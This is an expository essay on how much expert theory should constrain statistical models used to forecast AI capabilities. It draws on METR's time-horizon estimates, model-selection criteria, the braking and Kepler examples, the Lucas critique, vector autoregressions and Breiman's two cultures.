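# How much expert theory should constrain the statistical models used to evaluate AI systems

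## Choosing a model when the system is poorly understood

People who evaluate AI systems record which tasks a system completes, then use a statistical model to estimate what it can do or forecast what later systems will do. The test results are often not enough to determine which model to use. METR, a research non-profit, publishes the best-known series of such estimates. It reports each new system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes half the time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, compares four growth curves that fit them about equally well. Under one curve, AI systems reach month-long tasks around November 2027, under another around September 2028, and under a third, which levels off, they almost never do. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities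 Increasing Exponentially?*, accept that the data alone can't rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. Forecasters therefore have to choose a curve based on something other than fit.

A statistical *model* is a formula that gives the probability of each possible result. It usually has a few adjustable numbers, called *parameters*. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that bring it closest to the data. *Model selection* means choosing one model, or a weighting of several, from a set of candidates. A *theoretical constraint* is anything experts fix before they look at the data. Forecasters of economies, elections and epidemics also have to decide how much to fix in advance, and they have a longer record of successes and failures than AI evaluators do.

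### What experts can fix in advance

Constraints on a model range from weak to strong, as the example of braking a car can illustrate. An engineer measures how far a car travels under full braking from 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres per second (about 29 to 72 km/h) and wants to predict the distance from 40.

The weakest constraint the engineer can impose is which *variables* affect stopping distance: speed and road surface, say, but not the colour of the car. A stronger one is the *sign* of an effect, here that faster cars generally need more road to stop. *Monotonicity* is a bit stronger still, because it requires every increase in speed to lengthen the stopping distance. *Functional form*, the shape of the curve, is a much stronger constraint. A braking car has to shed kinetic energy that grows with the square of its speed, against a roughly constant friction force, so the distance should be $d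 = cv^2$. A *parameter value* is the strongest constraint. If the engineer knows that the tyres and road allow a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, then $c = 1/16$ and she can predict the distance without any tests.

AI evaluators make the same commitments. METR fixes a functional form for the *success curve*, the assumed relation between a task's length and the chance that a system completes it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve that lets difficulty rise with task length in any monotone way. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, observes that a theory is usually not detailed enough to yield a single statistical model, so researchers consider a set of them.

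### Why the closest fit can predict badly

Suppose $c = 1/16$ is the truth. The true distances at the four test speeds are then 4, 9, 16 and 25 metres. Suppose also that each measurement carries a random error with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and that the engineer, who does not know the law, tries four curves. For each one, the expected squared error on a new measurement splits into three parts, a decomposition that Shmueli puts at the centre of her argument:

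$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The noise is the scatter of the measurements, here $2^2 = 4$. *Bias* is the gap between the truth and the curve's average prediction over many repeats of the whole experiment. *Variance* is how much the prediction varies from one repeat to the next. The table below shows the results averaged over the four test speeds. The last column gives the forecast for 40 metres per second, plus or minus one standard deviation.

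| Curve | Parameters | Bias² | Variance | Expected squared error at the test speeds | Forecast at 40 m/s (truth: 100 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $cv^2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 100 ± 6 |
| Straight line, $a + bv$ | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 59 ± 6 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 100 ± 390 |
| Proportional, $cv$ | 1 | 12.2 | 1 | 17.2 | 41 ± 3 |

The cubic has four parameters, so it passes exactly through any four points. It still predicts new measurements worse than the straight line, even though the line has the wrong shape, because the cubic also fits the measurement errors in the sample. This is called *overfitting*. Pitt and Myung, in *When a good fit can be bad*, argue for this reason that the goal should be how well a model generalizes to new data. If the measurement error is cut to 1 metre, however, the cubic predicts better than the line, with an expected squared error of 2 compared with 2.5.

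The two one-parameter curves show that theory can either reduce error or increase it. The correct law removes most of the variance and adds no bias, for a total error of 5. Assuming that distance is proportional to speed gives a total error of 17.2, far worse than fitting a cubic with no theory.

A simpler model can predict better than the correct one. Shmueli finds that a true regression with several predictors predicts better with some of them left out when the data are noisy, the omitted effects are small, the predictors are highly correlated or the sample is small. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, show the same thing by simulation. They generated series in which each value depended on the previous ten, then fitted models that used anywhere from the previous one to the previous fifteen values. The true ten-value model predicted best with 2,000 or 3,000 observations,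 but a model that used fewer values predicted better with 100 or 500.

### The standard tools

Since fit alone rewards the cubic, statisticians correct it. The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) is

$$\text{AIC} = -2\ln\hat{L} + 2k$$

where $\hat{L}$ is the probability the model gives to the data at its best-fitting parameter values and $k$ is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The idea is to estimate, from the data in hand, how well the model would predict a fresh sample from the same source. When the noise level is known and the errors are normal, the formula reduces, up to a constant, to the sum of squared misses divided by the noise variance, plus $2k$. For the braking curves it averages 5, 7, 8 and 17.2, the same as the expected errors in the table. (The match is exact because there are four tests and the noise variance is four; otherwise the two are proportional.) So AIC recovers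 the right ranking without knowing the truth, at least on average. On any one set of four tests, though, the line's AIC scatters around its mean with a standard deviation of about 2.8, while the gap between line and cubic is 1.

AIC assumes that the data points are independent. The derivation of its penalty also assumes that the model can represent the true distribution of the data, although AIC often works tolerably well when the model can't.

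The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) replaces the 2 with the logarithm of the number of data points, $n$:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\ln\hat{L} + k\ln n$$

BIC's penalty is heavier than AIC's when there are eight or more data points. BIC is meant to find the most plausible model, and *Are you sure?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in equation-fitting, notes that BIC assumes the true model is among the candidates. If it is, Ding and colleagues report, the chance that BIC picks it approaches one as the data grow. AIC has no such guarantee, but when none of the candidates is true, it predicts about as well as the best of them in large samples. BIC's assumption is hard to believe for a system nobody understands well.

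*Cross-validation* compares models by testing their predictions instead of using a formula. The analyst splits the data into, for example, five parts, fits each model on four, scores its predictions on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. In the leave-one-out version each part is a single data point, and Ding and colleagues note that in large samples this agrees with AIC under suitable conditions. Cross-validation works even for models without a fixed number of parameters, but it requires data whose order is irrelevant, which is hard to meet when studying anything that develops over time.

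Predictions can be scored with the *log score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. Higher is better, though some authors flip the sign. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that occurred scores −0.22, one who gave it 20% scores −1.61, and one who gave it 0% scores minus infinity. The leave-one-out log scores of the four AI growth curves, summed over the data, differed by at most about 6 points.

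Ranking models by score always puts one first, even when the ranking is meaningless. *Assessing the Significance of Model Selection in Ecology* (2020) therefore proposes testing whether the selection result is statistically significant and choosing a model only if it is. This approach seems right, though few analysts follow it.

### Predictions beyond the data

None of these tools measures the accuracy of the forecast the engineer wanted. The straight line is off by no more than about a metre on average at any of the test speeds, and it has a better AIC than the cubic. But at 40 metres per second its prediction is 41 metres too short. Its margin of error there is about the same as the true law's, so she couldn't tell from its output that the forecast was wrong.

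*Extrapolation* is prediction for conditions outside the range of the data, and the standard criteria exclude it by definition. Ding and colleagues define the best model by its loss on new data with the same distribution as the old. Van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, points out that AIC and cross-validation implicitly treat the test inputs as identical to the training inputs, which in the braking case means new stops from the old speeds. The philosopher Malcolm Forster, in *Predictive Accuracy as an Achievable Goal of Science*, calls the kind of predictive accuracy that AIC selects for "interpolative".

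Van Ommen proposes a modified AIC whose penalty grows as the point to predict moves away from the data, so it favours simpler models far from the data. This guards against the cubic's ± 390 metres but does much less about the line's bias, because the derivation again assumes that each model contains the truth. For the braking tests at 40 metres per second, the criterion averages 39.8 for the straight line and 44.9 for the true law (lower is better), so it would tend to pick the line.

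The engineer could also hold out her fastest test, fit the line to the other three and see how far it misses. The miss would average 3.3 metres, but its random scatter is 3.7 metres, so she could not tell from one held-out test that the line was diverging from the truth.

The physics of braking is the same at 40 metres per second as at 20. In *AIC and the challenge of complexity*, Moll, Steel and Montgomery doubt that anything similar holds for complex systems. AIC assumes that the same probability distribution generates both the data used to fit a model and the data the model predicts. Using the reintroduction of wolves to Yellowstone National Park as their case, they argue that this assumption is unlikely to hold for the future of a complex system. AI development looks like such a system, because training methods, spending and the tests themselves all change from year to year.

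### Thick and thin theories

Extrapolation sometimes works very well, and celestial mechanics is the standard example. *Model Selection, Simplicity, and Scientific Inference* (Myrvold and Harper, 2002) compares two curves relating the distances and orbital periods of the six planets from Mercury to Saturn. One is Kepler's law, which makes the period proportional to the distance raised to the power 3/2. The other is a quartic, a polynomial with five free coefficients. The quartic fits better. A least-squares quartic misses no planet's period by more than 0.002 years, while Kepler's law misses Saturn's by about a tenth of a year. If all future data were new measurements of the same six planets, the quartic would still predict them better.

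Astronomers discovered Uranus in 1781, at about 19.2 times the Earth's distance from the sun. The same quartic gives it an orbital period of roughly 170 years, about twice the correct value of 84 years that Kepler's law gives.

A preference for simple curves is not enough to explain why anyone was entitled to trust Kepler's law out there. Myrvold and Harper find the warrant in Newton. He proved that the exponent 3/2 holds for the system of planets exactly when the sun's pull weakens with the square of distance, so Kepler's exponent *measures* something physical. Newton also had a second, independent way to measure it. If an orbit swings round by $p$ degrees on each revolution, the pull varies with distance to the power

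$$\gamma = \left(\frac{360}{360+p}\right)^2 - 3$$

An orbit that doesn't rotate implies a force exponent of exactly −2, and a drift of one degree per revolution would imply −2.006. Each planet's orbit also gives a separate estimate of the sun's pull at any distance. At seven times the Earth's distance, the six estimates range from 0.8055 to 0.8120, a spread of under one per cent. The quartic's coefficients don't measure any physical quantity, and there is no reason to expect them to hold beyond Saturn.

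A *thin theory* is one that rules out few possible results and has passed few tests on data it was not built from. Newton's theory of gravity was thick in both respects, because even a very small drift in an orbit would have counted against the inverse-square law, and measurements from different planets repeatedly agreed.

AI evaluation has little theory behind it. The usual success curve is logistic, a smooth S-shape in which the chance of success falls as the logarithm of task length rises. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which compares people and AI systems on a public collection of mathematical programming problems, calls that curve "a convenient functional form" and says it does not describe how a system's reasoning degrades as tasks get harder. The paper also tries exponential decay and gets closely matching rankings of the systems. Existing theory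 permits both curves, so it does little to narrow the choice of model. Nguyen and Fithian also note that there is no reason in advance to expect the relation between task length and difficulty to keep its present shape on tasks longer than those in the current set.

### Data points and outcomes

When theory offers little guidance, the choice of model depends more on the data, and the number of rows can overstate how much evidence the data contain. AI test results run to thousands of rows, but the relevant count is of *outcomes*, meaning resolved cases against which someone can score a forecast. Correlated cases count as fewer outcomes than the same number of independent ones.

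Suppose a clerk copies each braking result ten times and the engineer treats the forty rows as independent. The misfit part of AIC grows tenfold while the penalty stays the same. The cubic's average AIC is still 8, but the straight line's is now 34 and the true law's is 32. AIC is meant to prevent overfitting, but it now favors the overfitted cubic even though the copies added no information. Leave-one-out cross-validation fails in the same way because nine copies of every held-out point remain in the training data.

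Real repetitions are rarely exact copies, and a standard formula covers the cases in between. If $m$ results share a correlation $\rho$, their average is worth about

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Ten runs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8.

In METR's data, which cover 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, repeated attempts at the same task by the same system are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. The tasks also fall into 79 families of similar problems. Nguyen and Fithian therefore hold out whole families when they cross-validate, and they treat families as the units when they calculate margins of error.

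The number of outcomes also depends on the question. Seventy-nine families may be enough to say something about how success varies with task length. For the trend across systems, what matters is the number of systems, and Ge and colleagues had 15 at the frontier. No outcomes have yet resolved for the claim that a given curve will hold until 2028. The small number of systems also affects how much weight to give the gap of up to 6 points between the growth curves. If the results were independent, a 6-point gap would be strong evidence, because it would mean that one curve gave the held-out data about 400 times the probability that another did. But the results come from the same few systems attempting the same tasks, so the gap is probably much weaker evidence, and *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* treats it as no real difference.

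### Four ways to divide the work

Forecasters in other fields have settled on four broad answers to who or what should choose the model. Which answer they favor depends on three questions: How many outcomes are there? Does the forecast go beyond the range of the data? How good is the theory?

1. Should experts fix the form of the model from theory, because a short record cannot separate good forms from bad ones?
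2. Should analysts take whichever model has forecast best so far, however little theory stands behind it?
3. Should theory enter as a weight that contrary data can reduce, and if so, how heavy should it be at the start?
4. Should analysts decline to choose, and report the forecast of every model that the data have not ruled out?

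## First position: theory should fix the form of the model

Economists have argued the longest for fixing a model's form from theory. Their argument began with a dispute about business cycles, the irregular swings between boom and recession. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the National Bureau of Economic Research published *Measuring Business Cycles*. They recorded the timing, length and size of the swings in many economic series and put off explaining them. Koopmans (1947) reviewed the book in *Measurement Without Theory* and objected to measuring the swings before explaining them. He belonged to the Cowles Commission, a rival group that built models from equations for how consumers and firms behave.

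Koopmans granted that Burns and Mitchell had a good precedent in Kepler, who found his laws by sifting measurements long before Newton explained them. But he thought economists were in a different position. They could not experiment on a whole economy, whereas Newton could draw on Galileo's experiments as well as Kepler's laws. However, they already knew more about the motives of consumers and firms than Kepler knew about the motion of bodies, so Koopmans concluded that they should use this knowledge from the start.

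One of Koopmans's complaints was about the choice of variables. Burns and Mitchell looked for long-run changes in seven series, among them pig-iron production and railroad stock prices, and defended the selection in a few lines. Koopmans replied that nobody can say which series are relevant without some idea of how the fluctuations arise. This was a little unfair, since Mitchell had surveyed nine theories of the cycle in an earlier book.

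Koopmans also thought that Burns and Mitchell were wasting data. They had found that random variation from one cycle to the next almost hid any systematic change. Each of their measures summarised a whole cycle, so they had only as many observations as there were cycles. A model of month-to-month behaviour could use the data from every month. Koopmans admitted that the extra information is only as good as the assumptions behind the model, which often can't be tested with the same data.

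His most important complaint was that a regularity is "an instrument of unknown reliability" for prediction when nobody has traced it to the behaviour behind it. The regularity may fail when habits, technology or policies change, and it does not show which changes matter.

### Why the data alone do not reveal the mechanism

Data may also fail to show the behaviour at all, however many observations there are. Take a market in which buyers want $q = 10 - p + u$ units at price $p$, and sellers offer $q = p + v$. The terms $u$ and $v$ are independent random shifts in demand and supply, with equal variance. Each observed price and quantity is a point where the two lines cross, so

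$$p = \frac{10+u-v}{2}, \qquad q = \frac{10+u+v}{2}$$

The covariance of $p$ and $q$ is proportional to the variance of $u$ minus the variance of $v$. This difference is zero, so a line fitted to the data is flat. Yet when the price rises by one unit, buyers cut their purchases by one unit and sellers raise their output by one.

Suppose an economist knows that rainfall shifts supply and has no direct effect on demand. She can then use the price changes that rain causes to trace out the demand line and measure its slope. Economists call the problem of isolating one such relationship *identification*. Koopmans argued that without experiments they can solve it, if at all, only by specifying which variables enter each equation, and perhaps how those variables combine. How well an equation fits is a poor guide to which variables belong in it, because economic series move together so closely that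 many combinations of a few of them fit well (Koopmans 1941).

Rutledge Vining, a junior member of the National Bureau's staff, replied in 1949. He argued that Burns and Mitchell were still looking for hypotheses, so methods for testing hypotheses were premature. He also doubted that the behaviour of a whole economy follows from the motives of the people in it, and pointed out that Koopmans had offered no evidence that the Cowles group's own equations were stable. (Christopher Sims later made a similar objection to restrictions that modellers imposed without testing.) Koopmans answered that economists have unusually direct access to their subject, since they are economic agents themselves and can interview others.

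Vining's point about stability seems right. Koopmans had shown that forecasting the effects of a policy requires a theory, but not that his theory was good enough. Interviews can reveal what a firm's managers are trying to do without revealing how thousands of firms interact.

### Relations that survive a change

Koopmans needed a way to tell which relations would last. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo had supplied the concept three years earlier in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). He asks the reader to imagine testing a car on a flat, dry road and recording its top speed at each position of the throttle. The resulting curve may be very accurate and useful to a driver, but it holds only while the road and every working part of the car stay the same. The laws of friction and thermodynamics, by contrast, hold even when these change.

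Haavelmo, who took the term from Ragnar Frisch, called a relation *autonomous* to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. He imagined the set of all structures the economy might plausibly have, and defined a relation's degree of autonomy by how large a part of that set satisfies it, with size measured by importance or credibility. A relation derived by combining several others can't be more autonomous than any of them, and is usually less so.

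He also separated a variable's *potential* influence, the difference it would make if it changed, from its *factual* influence, the difference it made in a particular set of data. If the engineer runs all her braking tests on a dry road, road surface has no factual influence, and any criterion that penalises extra parameters will drop it. On a wet road that halves the deceleration, the car needs 50 metres instead of 25 to stop from 20 metres per second. With the physical law, $d = cv^2$, she can re-estimate $c$ from one accurate wet test and correct the forecast at every speed, whereas she would have to fit the straight line again from a new set of tests.

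Haavelmo thought economists often made the mistake of discarding parts of a theory because data from a limited period looked simpler than the theory said they should, when those parts would have explained a later break. Shmueli's finding that leaving out true predictors can improve predictions is compatible with his view, because it concerns new data from the same source. Haavelmo had no procedure for finding autonomous relations, and called finding them an art that depends on intuition and factual knowledge.

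### The Lucas critique, worked through

The best-known application of these ideas concerns the *Phillips curve*, a fitted relation in which unemployment is low when inflation is high. By the early 1970s, most large econometric models contained a version of it. Simulations with these models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, explained how such a curve could fit past data well and still be useless for predicting the effects of that policy. He worked with output instead of unemployment; unemployment normally falls when output rises.

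Start with a firm that sees the price of its own product but not the general price level. If its price has risen relative to others, the firm gains by producing more. If all prices have risen together, it doesn't. The firm has to guess how much of any surprise in its own price is a relative change. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the general price level around what firms expected, and $\tau^2$ the variance of relative prices. The best guess is that the relative change makes up a share

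$$\theta = \frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

of the surprise. If firms raise output by $\beta$ per cent for each per cent of perceived relative increase, then averaging over all firms gives

$$\text{output above normal} = \theta\beta\,(\text{inflation} - \text{expected inflation})$$

Now put in some illustrative numbers. Let $\beta = 1$ and let the two variances be equal, so that $\theta\beta = 0.5$. Inflation has varied around 2% for years, and firms expect 2%. An econometrician who regresses output on inflation finds

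$$\text{output above normal} = 0.5 \times \text{inflation} - 1$$

If inflation varies randomly around its average, adding last year's inflation doesn't improve the fit. AIC and cross-validation would tend to select the simple line, and that choice would be right for any new data from the same period.

The government uses the line to predict that 6% inflation will keep output 2% above normal, and adopts 6% as its policy. At first the forecast is correct, because firms still expect 2%. Once they expect 6%, the constant in the equation falls from −1 to −3, and output returns to normal while inflation stays at 6%. If the new policy is also more erratic, the slope changes. Doubling $\sigma$ reduces $\theta$ to 0.2, because firms learn to attribute more of each price rise to general inflation.

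Economists had tried to check for this by adding past inflation to the equation and summing the inflation coefficients. A sum of zero would mean no permanent gain. Lucas showed that the check doesn't work. Suppose, in the same example, that half of each year's inflation carries over to the next. The fitted coefficients are 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.25 on last year's. They sum to 0.25, which would mean a lasting gain of a quarter of a per cent of output for every point of inflation, although the true gain is still zero.

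Errors of this kind can be large. Lucas re-examined estimates of how a tax credit affects business investment. The estimates assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent, but a temporary credit gives firms a reason to invest before it ends. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, he calculated an effect about 4.5 times as large as the permanent-credit assumption implies, though he expected more realistic delays to reduce the figure somewhat.

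Lucas credited most of his argument to earlier economists. His example did not establish what had happened to the actual Phillips curve. He noted that the fitted curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation then under way, but not the unfavourable shift that followed. Keynesian economists later tested for shifts in behaviour and mostly explained the combination of high inflation and high unemployment in other ways. Lucas's argument is logically valid whichever account of the 1970s is correct.

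### The premises of the argument

Without the economics, the case for theory looks like this:

1. A fitted pattern lasts only as long as the process that produces it.
2. The forecasts that matter concern conditions in which that process may have changed.
3. Only a theory of the process can say which relations survive the change.
4. Theory should therefore fix the form of the model.

The claim that patterns last only as long as their causes is a good rule with exceptions. A pattern that depends on many relations is fragile. If it needs five independent relations to hold, and each has a 90% chance of lasting another decade, the pattern has a 59% chance. But patterns sometimes outlast big changes in their causes. Burns and Mitchell were surprised to find only slight changes in business cycles while the organisation of the economy changed thoroughly. Koopmans thought their tests were too weak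 to detect the changes. He may be right, but weak tests are not evidence that the cycles had changed more.

Whether the important forecasts concern changed conditions depends on the user. Lucas explicitly exempted short-term forecasting from his criticism, and thought the econometric models were good at it and improving. He objected to using the same models to compare policies that nobody had tried.

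The premise that theory identifies which relations will last in new conditions fails when theory is thin. A correct theory of the process does identify them, but a thin one is consistent with several mechanisms, each implying that different relations will last. A forecaster who picks the wrong mechanism applies it to the new conditions, and the model's margin of error won't reflect the mistake, because the calculation assumes that the mechanism is right. Of the four braking curves, the one that made distance proportional to speed had the narrowest margin of error and the largest error.

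Even a largely correct theory can lead to poor forecasts. Suppose a forecaster accepts Lucas's account, assumes that firms will fully believe an announced move to 6% inflation, and so predicts no gain in output. But suppose firms actually close only half of the gap between expected and actual inflation each year, so that output is 2% above normal in the first year, 1% in the second and 0.5% in the third. The old Phillips curve predicts 2% every year. That is exactly right in the first year, as far off as the forecaster's prediction in the second, and further off only from the third year onwards. Lucas's account correctly implies that the gain will fade, but it doesn't determine how fast.

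The search for deeper mechanisms also has no obvious stopping point. Lucas proposed comparing fixed policy rules that everyone understands. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showed that Lucas's own critique applies to this strategy, because if governments can change their rules, people have reason to forecast those changes too. Haavelmo had allowed for this when he wrote that any system of relations might follow from a more basic one.

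### Can a wrong mechanism still be useful?

Structural modellers, who build models from stated mechanisms, can fairly reply that when such a model fails, the analyst has specific assumptions to examine, whereas the failure of a fitted line shows her only that something has changed. She can often test some of those assumptions before any policy changes. For example, the account of the Phillips curve above implies that output should respond less to inflation in countries where demand is more volatile, because $\theta$ is smaller there. Lucas and others tested this by comparing countries, which a plain regression for one country would not have suggested doing.

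This is a strong argument for writing mechanisms down but a weaker one for relying on them. The test across countries was possible because many countries had long records. When there are few outcomes to check against, a model's errors may not show until after someone has acted on its forecast. A failure also counts against the assumptions as a group, so the modeller can usually change the least important one and keep the rest. The reply therefore supports stating a mechanism and checking predictions that rival mechanisms don't share, but not fixing the model's form before those checks.

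### Without an accepted mechanism

In the strict version of this position, which Koopmans held, nobody should try to measure a behavioural equation that the available assumptions can't identify. By that standard, METR could publish the trend in time horizons as a summary of past systems, but it would have no basis for extending the trend to 2028. The trend resembles Haavelmo's throttle curve because it depends on spending, training methods and the choice of tasks.

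In a more workable version, the evaluator says which changes a forecast must stay accurate under, such as longer tasks or a new training method. She should also list the factors that hardly varied in her data. If every system in the record learned in much the same way, the record can't show how much the training method matters. The list should include developers' reactions, because once developers train systems to do well on a particular test, the relation between scores on that test and wider ability may shift, much as the Phillips curve did.

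AI evaluators have an advantage over economists because they can experiment. Koopmans's argument about identification applies to fields that can't. An evaluator can give the same system the same task with more time, fewer tools or reworded instructions, changing one thing at a time, and see which relations hold. These experiments could gradually supply the missing theory. They can't establish which relations will hold in future systems, because a relation that holds in every experiment on a current system may not hold in its successor.

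Short-range forecasting is still possible where experiments don't help. Lucas observed that the successful forecasters of his day mostly ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and shifted the constants when recent errors were all in the same direction. He thought this worked because the parameters usually drift slowly. An evaluator can use the same method to forecast how the next few AI systems will perform, without any theory of why they improve. The method doesn't support forecasts many years ahead, because a parameter that drifts for long enough can end up anywhere.

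## Second position: the forecasting record should choose the model

The forecasters Lucas praised refitted their equations often and made little use of theory. The second position turns their practice into a rule. Evaluators should score the forecasts of every candidate model and use the one that has done best, whether or not anyone can explain why. A model derived from theory can be one of the candidates, and if the theory is good, that model should forecast best.

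### Restrictions that nobody believed

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, attacked the theory built into the large economic models of the 1970s. To identify their equations, the modellers left most variables out of each one, much as the economist in the earlier example left rainfall out of the demand for a product. Sims called the resulting claims of identification "incredible", meaning that they could not be believed.

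One of his complaints was that modellers wrote their equations one at a time. One equation might explain how much households consume and another how much they work. But the same households make both choices, so economic theory implies that a variable that belongs in one equation also belongs in the other. The modellers also treated many variables as if nothing else in the economy affected them. A model developed with the Federal Reserve had more than 90 such variables, including the volume of exports, which its builders did not try to explain because doing so would have been a large project.

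Even the rainfall restriction is doubtful once buyers look ahead. Americans' taste for coffee doesn't depend on the temperature in Brazil, but Americans who read about a Brazilian frost may stockpile coffee before the price rises. The frost then shifts demand as well as supply, so economists can no longer use it to estimate the demand line. An economist can try to keep the method by assuming that frost affects demand only through the best available forecast of the price. Sims argued that this usually works only if the economist also knows how many past periods matter, which she doesn't.

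He still thought the large models made useful forecasts. False restrictions can reduce forecast errors when they remove more variance than they add bias, which is why the straight line beat the cubic at the braking test speeds. Modellers notice restrictions that fit very badly and drop them. Sims (1982) later described the restrictions as simplifications chosen not to conflict with the data, which may help a forecast but aren't prior knowledge. If he is right, a large model's forecasting success is poor evidence for its economic theory.

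### Vector autoregressions

Sims proposed a model with far fewer restrictions. In a *vector autoregression* (VAR), each variable depends on the recent past of every variable in the system, including itself:

$$x_t = A_1x_{t-1} + A_2x_{t-2} + \dots + A_nx_{t-n} + u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the list of variables at time $t$, each $A_i$ is a square table of coefficients, and $u_t$ is the part of $x_t$ that the past doesn't predict. Cooley and LeRoy point out in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics* that prior knowledge guides only the choice of variables and the number of past periods, $n$.

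Take a small example with invented numbers. Let $\pi$ be inflation and $u$ unemployment, both measured as distances from their averages, and suppose that the fitted equations are

$$\pi_t = 0.6\pi_{t-1} - 0.2u_{t-1}, \qquad u_t = 0.1\pi_{t-1} + 0.8u_{t-1}$$

If inflation is now 2 points above average and unemployment is 1 point below, the forecast for the next period is inflation 1.4 points above average and unemployment 0.6 points below. Feeding those values back into the model gives 0.96 above and 0.34 below for the period after that. The forecaster can make both forecasts without saying whether low unemployment causes inflation.

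Sims fitted VARs to quarterly data for the United States and West Germany, with six variables: money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices. He included the past four quarters of each variable, which makes $6 \times 6 \times 4 = 144$ coefficients. He then used the fitted models to test other economists' assumptions. Economists who estimated wage and price equations, including Phillips curves, often assumed that wages and prices respond to the rest of the economy without affecting it. The tests clearly rejected this assumption for both countries.

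Lucas's objection applies to VARs too, since their coefficients can shift when policy changes. Sims split his data at 1971 and found a significant change in the coefficients for both countries, mostly in the equation for import prices, which commodity prices had disrupted in 1973 and 1974. The other five equations showed no clear change, but the test could easily have missed one because the model had so many coefficients and the data covered so few quarters.

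Sims also thought that most policy decisions don't raise Lucas's problem. If a government has often changed a tax in the past, for reasons unrelated to the state of the market, the record shows what another change will do. Only a tax that nobody has tried requires separate estimates of supply and demand. He accepted that choosing among entirely new policy rules requires a theory of expectations.

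The 1980 paper didn't show that VARs forecast better than the large models. The number of coefficients in a VAR also rises with the square of the number of variables. A VAR with twenty variables and four lags has 1,600 coefficients, but Sims had about a hundred quarters of American data. He saw that larger systems would need some further constraint and suggested looking for a Bayesian one.

### Breiman's two cultures

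Leo Breiman, a statistician who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, made a more general case in *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the first assume a model of how the data arose, such as a linear regression, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Members of the second treat the process as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well on data it hasn't seen. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, and he thought they were often fooling themselves. Conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism, so they may be wrong about nature if the model imitates it poorly.

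The usual checks offer little protection against a wrong model. Breiman simulated data with seven predictors and a controlled amount of curvature, and standard tests of fit didn't reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme. He preferred to hold back part of the data and measure the model's prediction errors on it.

Two of Breiman's consulting projects show how this works. In the 1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know whether a chemical compound contained chlorine without paying a chemist to study its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Breiman's team had 30,000 compounds of known structure. They built a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, on 25,000 of them and tested it on the other 5,000, where it was right about 95% of the time. The agency also wanted twelve hours' warning of high ozone in Los Angeles. The team fitted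 regressions to five years of data on more than 450 weather variables and tested them on the next two years. This test revealed that the regressions gave too many false alarms, and the project failed.

The chlorine project still used some theory. The team studied the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum and used that chemical knowledge to write 1,500 questions. The algorithm could use only those questions, and it chose among them based on the data to build the tree.

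Breiman's main example was his own method, the *random forest*, which builds many decision trees with some randomness in each and combines their predictions by vote. On a standard test of recognising printed letters, a single tree misclassified 12.4% of cases and a forest 3.4%. The forest also ranked first on each of four data sets that an earlier project had used to compare 18 methods.

Bradley Efron, one of the statisticians whose replies the journal printed, warned that new methods always look better than old ones in such comparisons, because it is easy to pick favourable examples or to put less effort into tuning the old method. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the forecasting record, since inventors often test their own methods, but it is less of a problem when somebody else sets the test.

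David Cox raised a more basic objection. He accepted, somewhat reluctantly, that a purely empirical method may be best when new cases closely resemble the old ones, as in short-term economic forecasting or flood warnings. But people often want predictions under quite different conditions. His examples were the future course of the British epidemic of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease, and the effect on cancer rates of cutting the medical use of X-rays by a tenth. He thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process.

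Breiman agreed. He wrote that when there are too few data to support a prediction but somebody still has to decide, it is reasonable to combine the available data with scientific common sense and knowledge of the subject. This large concession brings him close to the first position for the kind of question Cox had in mind.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have the longest record of testing experts against simple formulas. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case, giving each equal weight. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

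Paul Meehl's 1954 book collected about 20 comparisons of expert judgement with statistical formulas, and expert judgement clearly won none of them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the count to 136 studies of medicine and human behaviour. A result counted as a win if the gap was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard the formula won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and 64 were roughly tied. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies. The eight studies that experts won had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a field in which expert judgement should be preferred. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas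 were about 10% more accurate on average.

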